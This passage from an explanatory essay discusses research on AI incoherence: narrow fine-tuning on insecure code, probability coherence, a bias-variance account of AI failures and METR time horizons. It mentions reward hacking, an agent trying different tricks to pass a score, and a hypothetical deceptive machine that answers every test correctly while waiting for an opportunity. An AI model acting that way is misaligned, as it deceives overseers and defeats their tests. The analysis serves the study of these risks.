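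Training on one narrow thing made these models less stable, though people might expect it to produce a single-minded machine. The model that wrote insecure code also became worse at school mathematics, so some of its confusion may reflect a loss of ability. Graham and colleagues restored normal consistency in two other models, which had learned politically slanted economics, by adding ordinary examples to the training data.

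*Latent Coherence* (2026) examined whether the probability judgements of seven leading models fit together. Suppose a model estimates a 30 per cent chance of rain, a 50 per cent chance that a train will be late if it rains and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. Its overall estimate for a late train should be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22 per cent. If it answers 40 per cent, its judgements are incoherent, even if it gives the same four numbers every time. Models that reasoned longer were not reliably more or less coherent, and the two most coherent models reasoned the least. The link between longer reasoning and inconsistency therefore doesn't seem to hold for every kind of inconsistency.

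### When the training objective is wrong

Hägele and colleagues argue that language models are not naturally optimisers. They say very few possible complex systems steadily pursue a fixed objective, so developers should expect to work hard to build one that does. Critics replied that very few possible systems write grammatical English either, yet training produces them. One of the researchers accepted the comparison and said developers have to work hard to produce every such property. AI companies are already working hard to build systems that can complete long tasks, so this argument gives little reason to expect them to fail.

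Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In the revised blog post, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They say an AI that consistently pursues badly chosen goals is still a problem if training rewarded those goals.

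Their paper explains this by dividing bias into two parts. The first is the average difference between what the model does and what training rewards, and the second is the difference between what training rewards and what the developers wanted. Suppose the developers wanted the weight of the parcel's contents but accidentally trained the first parcel model on the weight with packaging, which is 0.2 kg more. The model still overestimates the weight it was trained on by 0.1 kg on average, so its total bias is 0.3 kg. Its error is the squared bias plus the variance, or 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Variance makes up half of that error, so the error-incoherence is 0.5.

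Now suppose a much more capable model overestimates the weight with packaging by only 0.01 kg, with a standard deviation of 0.03 kg. Its total bias is 0.21 kg, so its error is 0.0441 + 0.0009 = 0.045 and its error-incoherence is only 0.02. Almost all of the remaining error comes from the developers' mistake. Hägele and colleagues worry about this outcome, but they think their own tests had no important mistakes of this kind, which limits what their results can show about reward hacking.

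It also limits what they can show about superintelligence. One of the researchers defended the extrapolation by noting that trends measured in small AI systems have often continued in much larger ones. He added that a deceptive machine would show up as bias, since it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. This is true if the test includes that outcome, but a machine that answered every test question correctly while waiting for an opportunity would make no errors to measure.

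### Longer tasks

Amodei expects models to become more coherent over long periods as they become more capable, and the evidence on task length supports him. METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, reported horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

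METR warns that its current tasks can't give reliable estimates above 16 hours. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Neither caveat comes close to explaining an increase from one hour to 16.

Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in each hour of work. A one-hour horizon means a 50 per cent chance of failing each hour, while a 16-hour horizon means about a 4 per cent chance. With a 16-hour horizon, the model would complete about 84 per cent of four-hour tasks but only about 1 per cent of 100-hour tasks. It would persist at tasks much longer than a model with a one-hour horizon, but it would still be far from pursuing one goal endlessly.

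Longer horizons are compatible with the hot mess study's results, although some critics thought they refuted the study. Suppose an older model has an error of 0.90 on a long task, including 0.45 from variance, and a newer one has an error of 0.20, including 0.16 from variance. The newer model is far more persistent, and its answers vary less. Yet its error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, because its consistent error has fallen even more than its variance, from 0.45 to 0.04.

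Neither measure shows whether a model's preferences contradict one another. The agent that paid to swap A for C, C for B and B for A could make the same three trades in every attempt and keep trading all day. Its behaviour would be repeatable and persistent, but its preferences would be incoherent.

A time horizon also doesn't show what the failures have in common. A model that completes half of its 16-hour tasks might always complete the same half, or it might complete each task in half of its attempts. If each task counts as a single test, the model's error-incoherence is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. To find out which case is closer to the truth, researchers would have to give a model the same long tasks many times. They would also have to check whether the failed attempts served a common purpose, since an agent pursuing only a passing score might try a different trick each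 time.
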